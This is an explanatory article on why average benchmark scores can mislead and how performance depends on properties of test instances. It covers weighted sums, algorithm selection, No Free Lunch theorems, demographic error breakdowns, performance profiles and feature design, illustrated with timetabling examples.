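# Average benchmark scores and how performance depends on the properties of test instances

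## Test instances, averages and the properties behind them

Benchmarking compares algorithms or AI models by running them on the same test problems. Researchers in optimisation, machine learning and language modelling usually reduce each method's results to one number, most often a mean, and the method with the best mean counts as the best. But the mean depends on the choice of problems as well as on the method, and it does not show on which kinds of problem the method fails. Critics of this practice propose measuring properties of each test problem and examining how performance changes with them.

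### An evaluation as a table

Smith-Miles and Muñoz use university timetabling as an example throughout their 2022 tutorial, *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*. Every term, a university has to fit its lectures into rooms and time slots so that nobody has to be in two places at once. One university's courses, rooms and constraints for one term make up an *instance*, a single test problem given to an algorithm. For a language model, an instance may be one question, which researchers often call an *item*, as designers of tests for people do. In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, a 2020 survey of good practice, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish a general problem, such as timetabling, from its concrete instances, and to flag any claim that goes beyond the instances they tested.

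A *test suite*, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of instances. A *performance measure* is used to score a run. In timetabling, this could be the quality of the best timetable found after ten minutes of computing, or the time an algorithm takes to find an acceptable one. The simplest measure is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An *aggregate score* is one number that summarises performance over many instances. A *feature* is a measurable property of an instance, such as the number of courses or how tightly the lectures fill the rooms.

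All of this fits in one table with a row for each instance. Suppose two timetabling programs run on four universities, and a 1 marks an acceptable timetable:

| Instance | Courses | Lectures per 100 room slots | Solver 1 | Solver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University 1 | 40 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| University 2 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| University 3 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| University 4 | 140 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

Both solvers have a mean of 50%. Solver 1 failed at the two universities with crowded rooms, whereas Solver 2 failed at the two with many courses. Four rows are far too few to establish either pattern, but the two means give no hint of one. The software of Smith-Miles and Muñoz takes its input in this layout, with a row per instance and columns for an identifier, the source of the instance, its features, and the performance of each algorithm. Most published comparisons report little more than the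 averages of the performance columns.

### The average as a weighted sum

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the average in a general form. Let M be the set of instances, p(μ) the probability of meeting instance μ, and R(π, μ) the result of system π on it. Average performance is then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)], summed over all μ in M.

The E stands for an expected value, used because a system with random elements may score differently each time it runs on the same instance. In a plain mean over n instances, every p(μ) equals 1/n.

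Now sort the instances into kinds by some feature, say roomy and crowded universities. Adding up the terms within each kind gives

average = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + …,

where each w is the share of the suite that belongs to a kind and each m is the algorithm's mean performance on that kind. This is an exact identity, with no approximation in it. The w's come from whoever assembled the suite. Only the m's come from the algorithm.

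Take an algorithm A that solves 90% of easy instances and 40% of hard ones, and an algorithm B that solves 80% and 60%. Their averages depend on the mix:

| Share of easy instances | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75 | 74 |
| two thirds | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 50% | 65 | 70 |

If e is the share of easy instances, A scores 40 + 50e and B scores 60 + 20e, so A leads by 30e − 20 points. A beats B by 10 points on easy instances and trails by 20 on hard ones, so they tie when there are two easy instances for every hard one. In a suite of 100 instances with 70 easy ones, A wins. If four of the easy instances are replaced with hard ones, B wins by 73.2 to 73, although neither algorithm has changed.

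A reversal like this can happen only if each algorithm is better on some kind of instance. If B were ahead on both easy and hard instances, changing their shares could not put A ahead. This holds only if the instances within each kind are alike. The hard instances may be a mixture of, say, crowded universities and universities with awkward part-time staff, and a different mix of those two would change the m's.

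The effect is large in some real evaluations. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The paper points out that testing the system only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy without any change to the system.

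An average can also weight tasks in ways that nobody chose. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, comprises more than 200 tasks, and a simple average gives each the same weight. As Burnell and colleagues observe, a task on understanding sports then counts as much as one on causal reasoning. Differences in measurement scale also affect the weighting. In an example from Hernández-Orallo, results range from 0 to 1 on one problem and from 0 to 10,000 on another, so the second dominates the sum. The evaluator may want this if both results are in euros, but otherwise has to bring them to a common scale first.

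An evaluator could avoid shares by using the worst or the best case, which Hernández-Orallo lists beside the average. In the example, the worst case favours B (60 against 40) and the best case favours A (90 against 80), whatever the mix of the two kinds. The evaluator still has to choose between these cases, depending on how much failure matters. Hernández-Orallo adds that research teams sometimes pick the problems on which they test their own method, which can turn a supposed average case into a best case.

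### Rice's framework

Once it is clear that A is better on easy instances and B on hard ones, asking for an overall winner looks like the wrong question. A user could run A on some instances and B on others. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report that appeared in print in 1976, gave this idea a general form. The framework has four spaces, meaning sets of possible things, and mappings that lead from one to another. In the timetabling case it works like this:

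1. The problem space holds every instance that could arise, here any university in any year. One instance x comes out of it.
2. Feature extraction turns x into a list of m numbers, f(x), such as the number of courses and the crowding of the rooms. The list is a point in the feature space.
3. The selection mapping S takes that list and returns one member of the algorithm space, the set of available timetabling programs.
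4. The chosen program runs on x, and the result is a point in the performance space. It may consist of several numbers, for instance running time and quality of the timetable.
5. A norm, which is a rule for reducing several numbers to one, gives the performance that the user wants to maximise.

The aim is to find the mapping S with the best expected performance when instances come from a given distribution, according to *Algorithm Selection*, a definition from the research network COSEAL. This expected performance is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm may now differ from term to term. With A on the easy instances and B on the hard ones, the example gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 when 70% of instances are easy, six points above A alone. When half are easy, it gives 75, against 70 for B alone.

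These figures assume that the features distinguish hard instances from easy ones before any algorithm has run. S receives only f(x), not x, so it chooses the same program for two universities with identical feature values, even if one is far harder. If the only feature were the length of the university's name, S would have no useful information for choosing a program. Much of the difficulty of the approach is in finding features that bear on performance, which requires someone who knows the problem.

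In practice nobody has the whole problem space P either. Smith-Miles and Muñoz write I for the subset of instances with experimental results. A typical selector uses regression (fitting a formula to past data) on I to relate instance features to each algorithm's performance. For a new instance, it picks the algorithm with the best predicted performance. Whether this works outside I depends on how well I covers P. *Algorithm Selection for Search*, a survey of the field, mentions a proof that the selection problem is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can solve every case. The survey suggests that a mapping that generalises well may be preferable to the one with the best performance.

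### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no algorithm outperforms all others on average over the set of all possible problems. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recall that some researchers in the 1980s believed in such an algorithm.

Their setting is a search among a finite set X of candidate solutions, such as all the timetables a university could draw up. An objective function f gives each candidate a cost from a finite set Y, and each instance corresponds to one such function. The algorithm has no information about f except the costs of the candidates it has already tried, and it uses those to choose the next one. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct candidates, so an algorithm gets neither credit nor blame for trying one twice. After m trials it has produced a sequence d of m costs, and any measure of performance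 must be a function of that sequence, for example the lowest cost in it. For every pair of algorithms a₁ and a₂, the theorem is

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible objective functions f.

If every possible function counts equally, any given sequence of costs is as likely under one algorithm as under another, so all algorithms have the same average performance. This includes random search and even an algorithm that moves downhill when the goal is to find the highest point. Past trials carry no information about untried candidates, because across all functions each pattern of costs seen so far is followed equally often by every possible continuation.

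A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose exactly one of four candidate timetables works, and each is equally likely to be the one. Whatever order an algorithm tries them in, it is equally likely to succeed on the first, second, third or fourth attempt, so it needs 2.5 attempts on average. If we now assume that the fourth timetable never works, the order matters. An algorithm that tries the fourth timetable last needs 2 attempts on average, while one that tries it first needs 3.

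The example also illustrates a sharper theorem from 2001, which Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* summarises. For a restricted set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any member's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The four original possibilities meet this condition, but the three that remain do not.

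Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives a formula for their number. With four candidates and two possible costs, 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions are closed under permutation. With eight candidates, 511 out of roughly 10⁷⁷ are. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that these counts do not settle whether practical problems meet the condition, because such problems are not drawn at random from all sets. They respond that real problems have structure. For example, moving one lecture to another hour normally changes the cost of a timetable only a little. If neighbouring candidates can never differ by the full range of costs, the set is not closed under permutation, because some shuffle would put the worst timetable one move away from the best. A cap on the number of local minima (candidates better than all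 their neighbours) has the same consequence if it is below the possible maximum.

The theorem therefore does not imply that all timetabling programs are equally good at timetabling, or that comparing them is futile. Hernández-Orallo calls such readings a misunderstanding and considers it unrealistic to assume that a real problem and its opposite are equally probable. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026), which is aimed at routing and scheduling, finds that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on certain subsets of binary functions. Wolpert and Macready's theorem also does not cover measures such as running time, or branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates by examining partial solutions. Two algorithms with equal averages over all functions can still differ head to head, since one may beat the other badly on a few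 functions and lose narrowly on many.

Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces a uniform mix of all functions. For any other mix, they multiply an algorithm's performance on each function by that function's probability and add up the results, as in the weighted sum from the two-algorithm example. An algorithm does well when it suits the functions that hold most of the probability. But knowing that the mix is uneven does not help anyone choose an algorithm unless they also know how it is uneven. For the same reason, Wolpert and Macready argue, results on a few sample problems are a poor guide to other problems. Igel and Toussaint write that breaking the condition leaves room for a "Free Appetizer" but does not guarantee a free lunch.

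### Who made the critique

The call to study the properties of instances predates the theorem. Hooker's *Needed* (1993) called for an empirical science of algorithms and recommended finding out how performance depends on the characteristics of problems. His *Testing Heuristics* (1995) criticised the habit of testing algorithms by making them compete. Hooker worked in operations research, and the machine learning community came to the question separately. According to Smith-Miles (2008), in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, that community recognised in the early 1990s that a program can learn from data which algorithm to choose, but few people applied the idea beyond classification.

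From about 2010, Smith-Miles and colleagues developed instance space analysis, which extends Rice's framework with a two-dimensional map of the instances. They name that framework and the No Free Lunch theorems as the foundations of their method. They object to averages because researchers cannot check whether a test suite is diverse enough to support their conclusions, and because an average hides which types of instance an algorithm handles badly. In the 2020s, researchers who evaluate AI systems made much the same complaint. Writing in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues asked for results broken down by features of the instances, because users in areas such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving need to know how a system will perform in a particular situation.

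## Deciding whether an average answers the question

Sometimes an average is the right number to use. Suppose a ministry has to license one timetabling program for forty universities, and pays the staff who repair the clashes it leaves. It tries two programs on ten of the universities, picked at random, and counts the hours staff spend on repairs. The program with the lower mean will probably cost less. Its programmers may want to know that it does badly where rooms are crowded, but this would not change the ministry's choice.

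The mean works here because the ten universities resemble the forty that will use the program, an hour saved at one university offsets an hour lost at another, and the ministry has to choose one program for all forty. Many evaluations fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Suites that do not resemble real use

In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a keynote talk at a 2026 software testing conference, Böhme points out that significance tests on benchmark results usually treat the benchmark as a random sample of real instances. The ministry could draw such a sample because it had a list of its universities, but people who assemble benchmarks rarely have a list of all the instances that could arise.

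Relying on a single score also means assuming that everyone meets the same mix of instances. FuzzBench is a benchmark for fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding large numbers of generated inputs to other software. Böhme reports that if FuzzBench had contained smaller programs, LibFuzzer would have beaten all the other fuzzers. The published ranking may be fair for the mix in FuzzBench and still mislead someone who tests small programs.

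Hooker argued in 1995 that published benchmark suites drift away from real problems even when nobody cheats. Test problems usually first appear in a paper that presents a new algorithm, and that paper would not have been published unless the algorithm solved most of them. Problems that existing algorithms handle well are therefore more likely to get into print. Once researchers accept a set of problems as standard, it favors new algorithms that resemble the old ones. A method that is strong where the old ones are weak does poorly on the standard set, so its inventors are more likely to give up on it and journals are less likely to publish it.

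An invented example with 100 timetabling problems, 50 with crowded rooms and 50 with many courses, shows how strong the effect could be. The established program solves 40 of the crowded problems and 10 of those with many courses, and researchers publish only those 50. A new program solves 20% of the crowded problems and 80% of those with many courses. Both programs would solve 50 of the full 100. On the published problems, the established program scores 100%, while the new one would solve, on average, 8 of the 40 crowded problems and 8 of the 10 with many courses, or 32%.

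In practice the filter is weaker than this, because a paper can include some problems that its algorithm fails to solve. Hooker describes the mechanism but does not measure the size of its effect. The obvious remedies are also flawed. Randomly generated problems generally do not resemble real ones, and collecting more real problems helps only up to a point, since companies keep many of theirs secret and new kinds keep emerging. Hooker also doubts that researchers would recognise a representative set if they had one.

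Even a benchmark that starts out representative can become less reliable with repeated use. When developers check every change to a program against the same benchmark, they keep the changes that happen to suit it. Böhme warns that the score may then rise while performance on a hidden benchmark built in the same way stays level or falls.

### Errors that do not cancel out

The face classifier with 90% overall accuracy, mentioned in the previous section, was one of three commercial products that Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested. Two collections of faces in common use at the time consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more even set: 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from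 dermatology. The products made these errors, in per cent:

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and at least 61% of each product's errors, so each product's overall error rate depends heavily on their share. In one of the older collections, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's error rates for the four groups stayed the same, its overall error rate on that collection would be about 5%.

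Even with a more representative mix, a buyer who wants to know whether the product is fit for use on everyone needs the error rate of the worst-served group, which the average does not show. The ministry can trade off hours at one university against hours at another because it pays for both, but a woman whom the software misclassifies gains nothing from its accuracy on men.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap by repeating the comparison on the South African pictures alone, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on these pictures were on darker-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone was the cause, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the companies' training data.

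All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. In August 2018, a second test on the same photographs found that the gap between the groups with the lowest and highest error rates had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's product, which was not in the first test, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. This contrast suggests that publishing the breakdown prompted the other companies' repairs, but nobody measured Amazon's product in 2017, so we don't know how much it had improved.

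Such breakdowns have since become routine for face recognition, the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most face recognition algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Its *FRTE Demographics* page gives error rates by age, sex and race for the algorithms it tests, in a table last updated in March 2025.

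### When several methods are available

The ministry's third constraint, that everybody must use the same program, often doesn't apply. A university that can install two programs may do better by switching between them, as with algorithms A and B in the previous section. To do so, it needs to know which instances each program performs better on.

Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. If a hospital had to choose between the system and a radiologist, the overall result would favour the system. A hospital that can have both examine each image benefits because they fail on different patients, but it can learn this only from results for individual cases.

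### Uneven accuracy within a benchmark

For language models, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a check on whether a benchmark's average represents its parts. Their measure, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1. It starts from a division of the benchmark into k subdomains. Let wᵢ be the share of questions in subdomain i, aᵢ the model's accuracy there and μ its overall accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

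1. Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²). This equals 1 if accuracy in the subdomain matches the overall figure, and falls towards 0 as the two move apart.
2. pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ. Large subdomains with typical accuracy get a large p, and the p's add up to 1.
3. HARMONY = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k. This is the entropy of the p's, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its maximum.

The constant b determines how far from the overall accuracy still counts as close. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Applied to some invented models on a benchmark with three subdomains, the formula gives:

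| Shares of questions | Accuracies (%) | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 60, 60, 60 | 1.00 |
| equal | 70, 60, 50 | 0.98 |
| equal | 90, 60, 30 | 0.98 |
| equal | 80, 80, 20 | 0.63 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 60, 60, 60 | 0.58 |

HARMONY drops when one subdomain is far out of line with the others, as in the fourth row. But the second and third rows have the same value because b grows with the spread, even though accuracies differ three times as much in the third. The model in the last row gets the lowest value because one subdomain supplies most of the questions, even though the model's average is correct for every subdomain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend HARMONY to respond to the sizes of subdomains as well as to accuracy. A low value is therefore a reason to look at the separate accuracies, but a high value does not prove that they are close together. The researchers recommend publishing HARMONY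 next to accuracy and treat it as a complement to results by subdomain.

Most benchmarks do not come with suitable subdomains, so the method derives them from the model. It treats two questions as similar if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible words when answering them, and groups similar questions together. The groups can differ between models. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead used fixed groups based on the questions' meaning, the values changed by 0.11 on average but correlated strongly with the originals (0.90).

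They applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. To see how much the averages depended on the mix of questions, they removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, choosing questions that closely resembled others and cutting most where HARMONY was lowest. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. It often shifted by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions. The difference persisted when they removed the same proportion of questions from every benchmark, so the larger cuts do not explain it.

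The trimmed average is not necessarily better. If doctors mostly ask the kind of question that PubMedQA repeats, its original mix of questions may be closer to real use. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the trimming a diagnostic step and do not recommend it as a way to build benchmarks. The experiment shows that some published averages depend on how often similar questions recur.

The ranking of models can also change between subdomains. On a set of college physics questions, Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 58.8%, yet the smaller model led in special relativity, 71.4% to 57.1%. These percentages match five and four correct answers out of seven, so the lead may be a single question. In college biology, where HARMONY was higher, the models ranked in almost the same order in every subdomain.

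### Summaries that keep more than the mean

The simplest way to report more than a mean is to show the distribution of scores, for example as a histogram. This doesn't require measuring any property of the instances. A program with a mean of 50 may score about 50 on every instance, or it may score 100 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The histogram shows which, and a user who cannot tolerate complete failures will prefer the first kind of program.

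Researchers in optimisation often use performance profiles, which Dolan and Moré introduced in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002). Let t(p, s) be the time that solver s takes on problem p. The method divides this by the best time that any solver in the comparison achieved on the same problem:

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / min t(p, s′), where the minimum is over all solvers s′.

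A ratio of 1 means that the solver was the fastest, and a ratio of 3 that it took three times as long as the fastest. The profile of solver s is the share of problems on which its ratio is at most τ:

ρₛ(τ) = (number of problems p with r(p, s) ≤ τ) / (number of all problems).

Plotting this share against τ gives a rising curve for each solver. The curve's height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. A solver that fails on a problem gets a ratio larger than any for a solved problem, so the curve's height just before that ratio is the share of problems the solver solved.

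Take four problems and two solvers, with times in seconds:

| Problem | Solver 1 | Solver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 |
| Mean | 26.5 | 15.5 |

Solver 2 has the better mean because of the one long problem. In the profile, Solver 1 starts at 75% and Solver 2 at 25%, and both reach 100% at τ = 2. The mean is more useful to someone who pays for total computing time, while the profile is more useful if each problem matters equally, whatever its length.

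A profile depends on which other solvers are included. Suppose a third solver needs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 60 seconds. Solver 1 is now never the fastest, so it starts at 0%, while Solver 2 still starts at 25%. Their order at τ = 1 has reversed, although their times are the same as before. To compare two solvers, it is safer to draw a profile for those two alone.

Neither a histogram nor a performance profile shows why a solver failed. In the four-university table of the previous section, each solver succeeded twice and failed twice, so their histograms are identical, although one had trouble with crowded rooms and the other with many courses. A performance profile compares solvers on the same instance but doesn't record which instance that was. Shuffling the features among the rows of the table would leave every profile and histogram unchanged, so they can't help predict how a solver will do on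 a new instance with known features.

### What a single number is good for

Evaluators still have good reasons to publish averages. Burnell and colleagues, who want more detailed reporting, accept that a single figure allows comparisons at a glance. Breakdowns require somebody to annotate the instances, and smaller groups give less reliable results. A single figure is also easier to follow over time. Anyone who asks how fast AI models are improving overall, with no particular use in mind, needs a summary across many tasks.

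In some cases, averages are also the only data available. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to track AI progress. They collected 1,324 average scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. They can't simply take each model's mean over the benchmarks it was tested on, because new models tend to be tested on harder benchmarks than old ones, and many old benchmarks are now too easy to separate good models from better ones.

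Their solution is to estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The S-shaped function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b measures how quickly the score rises with capability. With α_b = 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score σ(1), or 73%, and one half a unit below it should score 27%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common still get comparable capability values if other models share benchmarks with each of them.

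The published index uses the same method with different units. In the paper's units, a capability of 0 matches the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, which is now easy for strong models. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. When the paper appeared in 2025, the capability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, GPT-5 is about one year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5.

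Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which they say is not true. It predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involves images, so a programmer who chose a model by the index alone could choose badly. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, contain faulty questions and often differ from real work. The formula probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, since few models have done well on them yet.

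Using averages also limits the method. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method would give the same questions about twice the weight. Ho and colleagues would prefer results for individual questions, which would remove this problem, but they wanted a wide range of tasks, and many benchmarks publish only averages.

### Choosing the weights

Every average has weights, and equal ones are a choice like any other. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, propose deriving them from the value of what each item tests. They start from the observation that AI developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, so the weights influence what the developers improve. The best weights are then those that steer this effort towards the most benefit, after costs. For a single item, the formula is

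v = xw / (x + rs).

Here w is the value to society of better performance on the item, x is how easily a developer can improve that performance, s is the score's random variation from one training run to another, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If the score has no random variation, the weight equals the value. With x = r = 1, a variation of 1 halves the weight, and a variation of 3 cuts it to a quarter. Variation lowers the weight because a heavy weight on an erratic item exposes the developer to the risk that real progress will not show in the score. For many items at once, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, with the matrices M and Σ in place of x and s, because one training effort can improve several items together.

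To estimate value, Haupt and colleagues used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how far they wanted AI to take over particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model then linked the items of OLMES, a collection of common benchmarks, to the work activities they most resemble. Only 6% of the links, weighted by strength, led to activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance, while more than a quarter led to activities where they wanted little or no AI. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items ranked below at least one general-knowledge item on both counts.

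That result depends on whose preferences count. The survey did not include students, scientists or consumers, some of whom might value mathematics more highly. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge this and call their choice one transparent criterion among several. Their estimates of cost and random variation come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and they have not yet published a final set of weights.

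They also found that, after allowing for difficulty, HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, had about three times the random variation of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This may be because HellaSwag's makers generated wrong answers that would look plausible to weak models, so a small change in a model's probabilities can change which ending it chooses. The makers built the suite around the failures of existing systems, which is the reverse of the selection that Hooker described.

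Weights that guide developers may not suit someone choosing between finished models. How easily a developer could improve performance on an item is irrelevant to that person, whose weights should reflect how often each kind of task will come up and how serious a failure would be. Because both differ from one user to the next, a benchmark's makers can leave the weighting to users by publishing the mean for each kind of instance. With algorithms A and B from the previous section, a user would then only have to judge whether more than two thirds of the instances they will face are easy. But the makers can publish these means only if they have recorded some property that separates the easy instances from the hard ones.

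## Choosing properties and varying them in controlled experiments

A practical way to find properties that separate easy instances from hard ones is to work out from an algorithm's design what would make it fail. Suppose a timetabling program places lectures one at a time and never moves a lecture once it has a slot. It gets stuck when the next lecture would clash with something in every remaining slot. This is more likely if the rooms are nearly full or if lectures late in the list clash with many others, so room occupancy and the number of clashes per lecture are worth measuring.

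Jooken, Leyman and De Causmaecker (2022), in *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions*, applied this reasoning to the problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Many solvers discard a partial packing once an optimistic estimate of its final value falls below the value of a packing they have already found. This tactic works poorly when nearly all full packings, meaning those with no room for another item, are about equally good. For example, with a limit of 10 kg and items of 7, 5, 4 and 3 kg, the full packings are 7 + 3, 5 + 4, 5 + 3 and 4 + 3. If every item is worth about 10 euros, all four packings are worth about 20 euros, so the solver can rarely rule one out early.

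Jooken and colleagues therefore included the number of full packings and the mean and variance of the packings' weights among their features. They used these and other features to predict the running time of Combo, the best solver known for the problem. The predictions were most accurate when the inputs included the new features.

### Kinds of feature

Size, meaning the number of courses, items or variables, is the easiest feature to measure. It usually affects performance but rarely explains it alone. Jooken and colleagues had earlier built a class of knapsack instances that were smaller than older ones and took much longer to solve.

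Evaluators often describe the structure of an instance with a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. In timetabling, each lecture is a point, and a line joins two lectures that cannot share a slot. The density is the number of lines divided by the number of possible pairs. Five lectures with four clashes have a density of 4/10, whether one lecture clashes with all the others or the clashes form a chain, but the number of lines per point has a higher variance in the first case. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, studied graph colouring, which here means fitting lectures into a fixed number of slots without clashes. Their results suggested that graphs with a high variance are generally easier.

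They also showed how trivial parts of an instance can distort such a feature. With three slots, a lecture that clashes with fewer than three others can always be placed after the rest, so a solver can set it aside until then. Suppose a hard core of 50 lectures has 135 clashes, so that each lecture clashes with 5.4 others on average. If we add 50 lectures that each clash with one lecture in the core, the average drops to 3.7, but the task is no easier. Cheeseman and colleagues removed such lectures before measuring. They believed that earlier researchers had found colouring easy because those researchers had left the trivial parts in.

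Tightness describes how little room the constraints leave. For timetabling, it could be measured by the number of lectures per 100 room slots, and for a knapsack, by the weight limit divided by the total weight of the items, which is 10/19 in the example above. Difficulty need not rise steadily with tightness, because few packings are possible when the limit is very low and almost everything fits when it is very high.

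In black-box optimisation, the algorithm can ask for the cost of any candidate solution but has no formula for it. The drag of an aircraft wing, for instance, may come out of a simulation. Researchers picture the costs as a landscape, with height standing for cost, and estimate its shape from a sample. Muñoz and Smith-Miles, in *Performance Analysis of Continuous Black-Box Optimization Algorithms via Footprints in Instance Space*, did this for 1,440 instances with 2 to 20 variables:

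1. For an instance with D variables, they picked 1000 × D points with a Latin hypercube design, which spreads points evenly along every axis.
2. They computed the cost at each point.
3. They calculated all features from this one sample, so that differences between features could not come from differences in sampling.

The features include how well a straight line or a quadratic fits the costs, how closely cost is related to distance from the best point, and how widely the good points are scattered. For example, if seven evenly spaced points have costs of 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, a straight line explains none of the variation and a quadratic explains all of it. These costs form a smooth bowl, which suits an algorithm that simply moves downhill.

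These estimates become less reliable as the number of variables grows. If we divide each axis into ten parts, two variables give 100 cells, and a sample of 2,000 points has an average of 20 per cell. Twenty variables give 10²⁰ cells, and the sample has only 20,000 points. Muñoz and Smith-Miles accept the loss of accuracy because avoiding it would require the sample size to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

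The result of a quick, simple algorithm can also serve as a feature. Muñoz and Smith-Miles describe a method that starts a local search from 50 random points and counts how many runs end at each low point. If nearly all the runs end at the same one, the landscape has few places where a search can get stuck. They left this method out of their study because it needs extra evaluations and cannot reuse the common sample. For timetabling, the feature could be the share of lectures that the one-at-a-time program places.

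For a program that learns from data, each dataset is one instance, and its features are statistics such as the number of rows and columns, the share of missing values and the balance between classes. Class balance matters because a program can reach 95% accuracy by always answering "healthy" if 950 of 1,000 patient records belong to healthy people. Asking what would make the algorithm fail helps here too. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, treats columns as independent evidence, so it counts the same evidence twice if two columns repeat one measurement. For a question given to a language model, the features can be ratings of the knowledge and reasoning needed to answer it.

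### Which features to keep

To help choose a solver for a new instance, the features have to be computed before the run, in much less time than the run takes. The 14 features of Jooken and colleagues do not meet this condition. Computing them and older features for two large sets of instances took about 540 hours of processor time, and for some instances the features can be harder to compute than the solution. Jooken and colleagues consider their features better suited to explaining difficulty than to choosing a solver.

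Computing landscape features can also take too many evaluations. In *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues (2023) allowed their optimisation algorithms 500 × D evaluations. A sample of 1000 × D points would need twice as many evaluations as such a run. Some properties, such as whether an instance has a solution, may be unknown until a solver has finished.

A feature should also make sense to the people who use the result. If a program tends to fail when lectures take up more than 90% of the room slots, a university can book more rooms, but it can do little with a threshold on an unnamed mixture of twenty measurements. The feature should also be defined for any instance, whatever its source. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham, in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods and the auctioneer has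 to find the best set of compatible bids. They generated instances from nine widely used distributions, but predicted difficulty from features that do not depend on the distribution.

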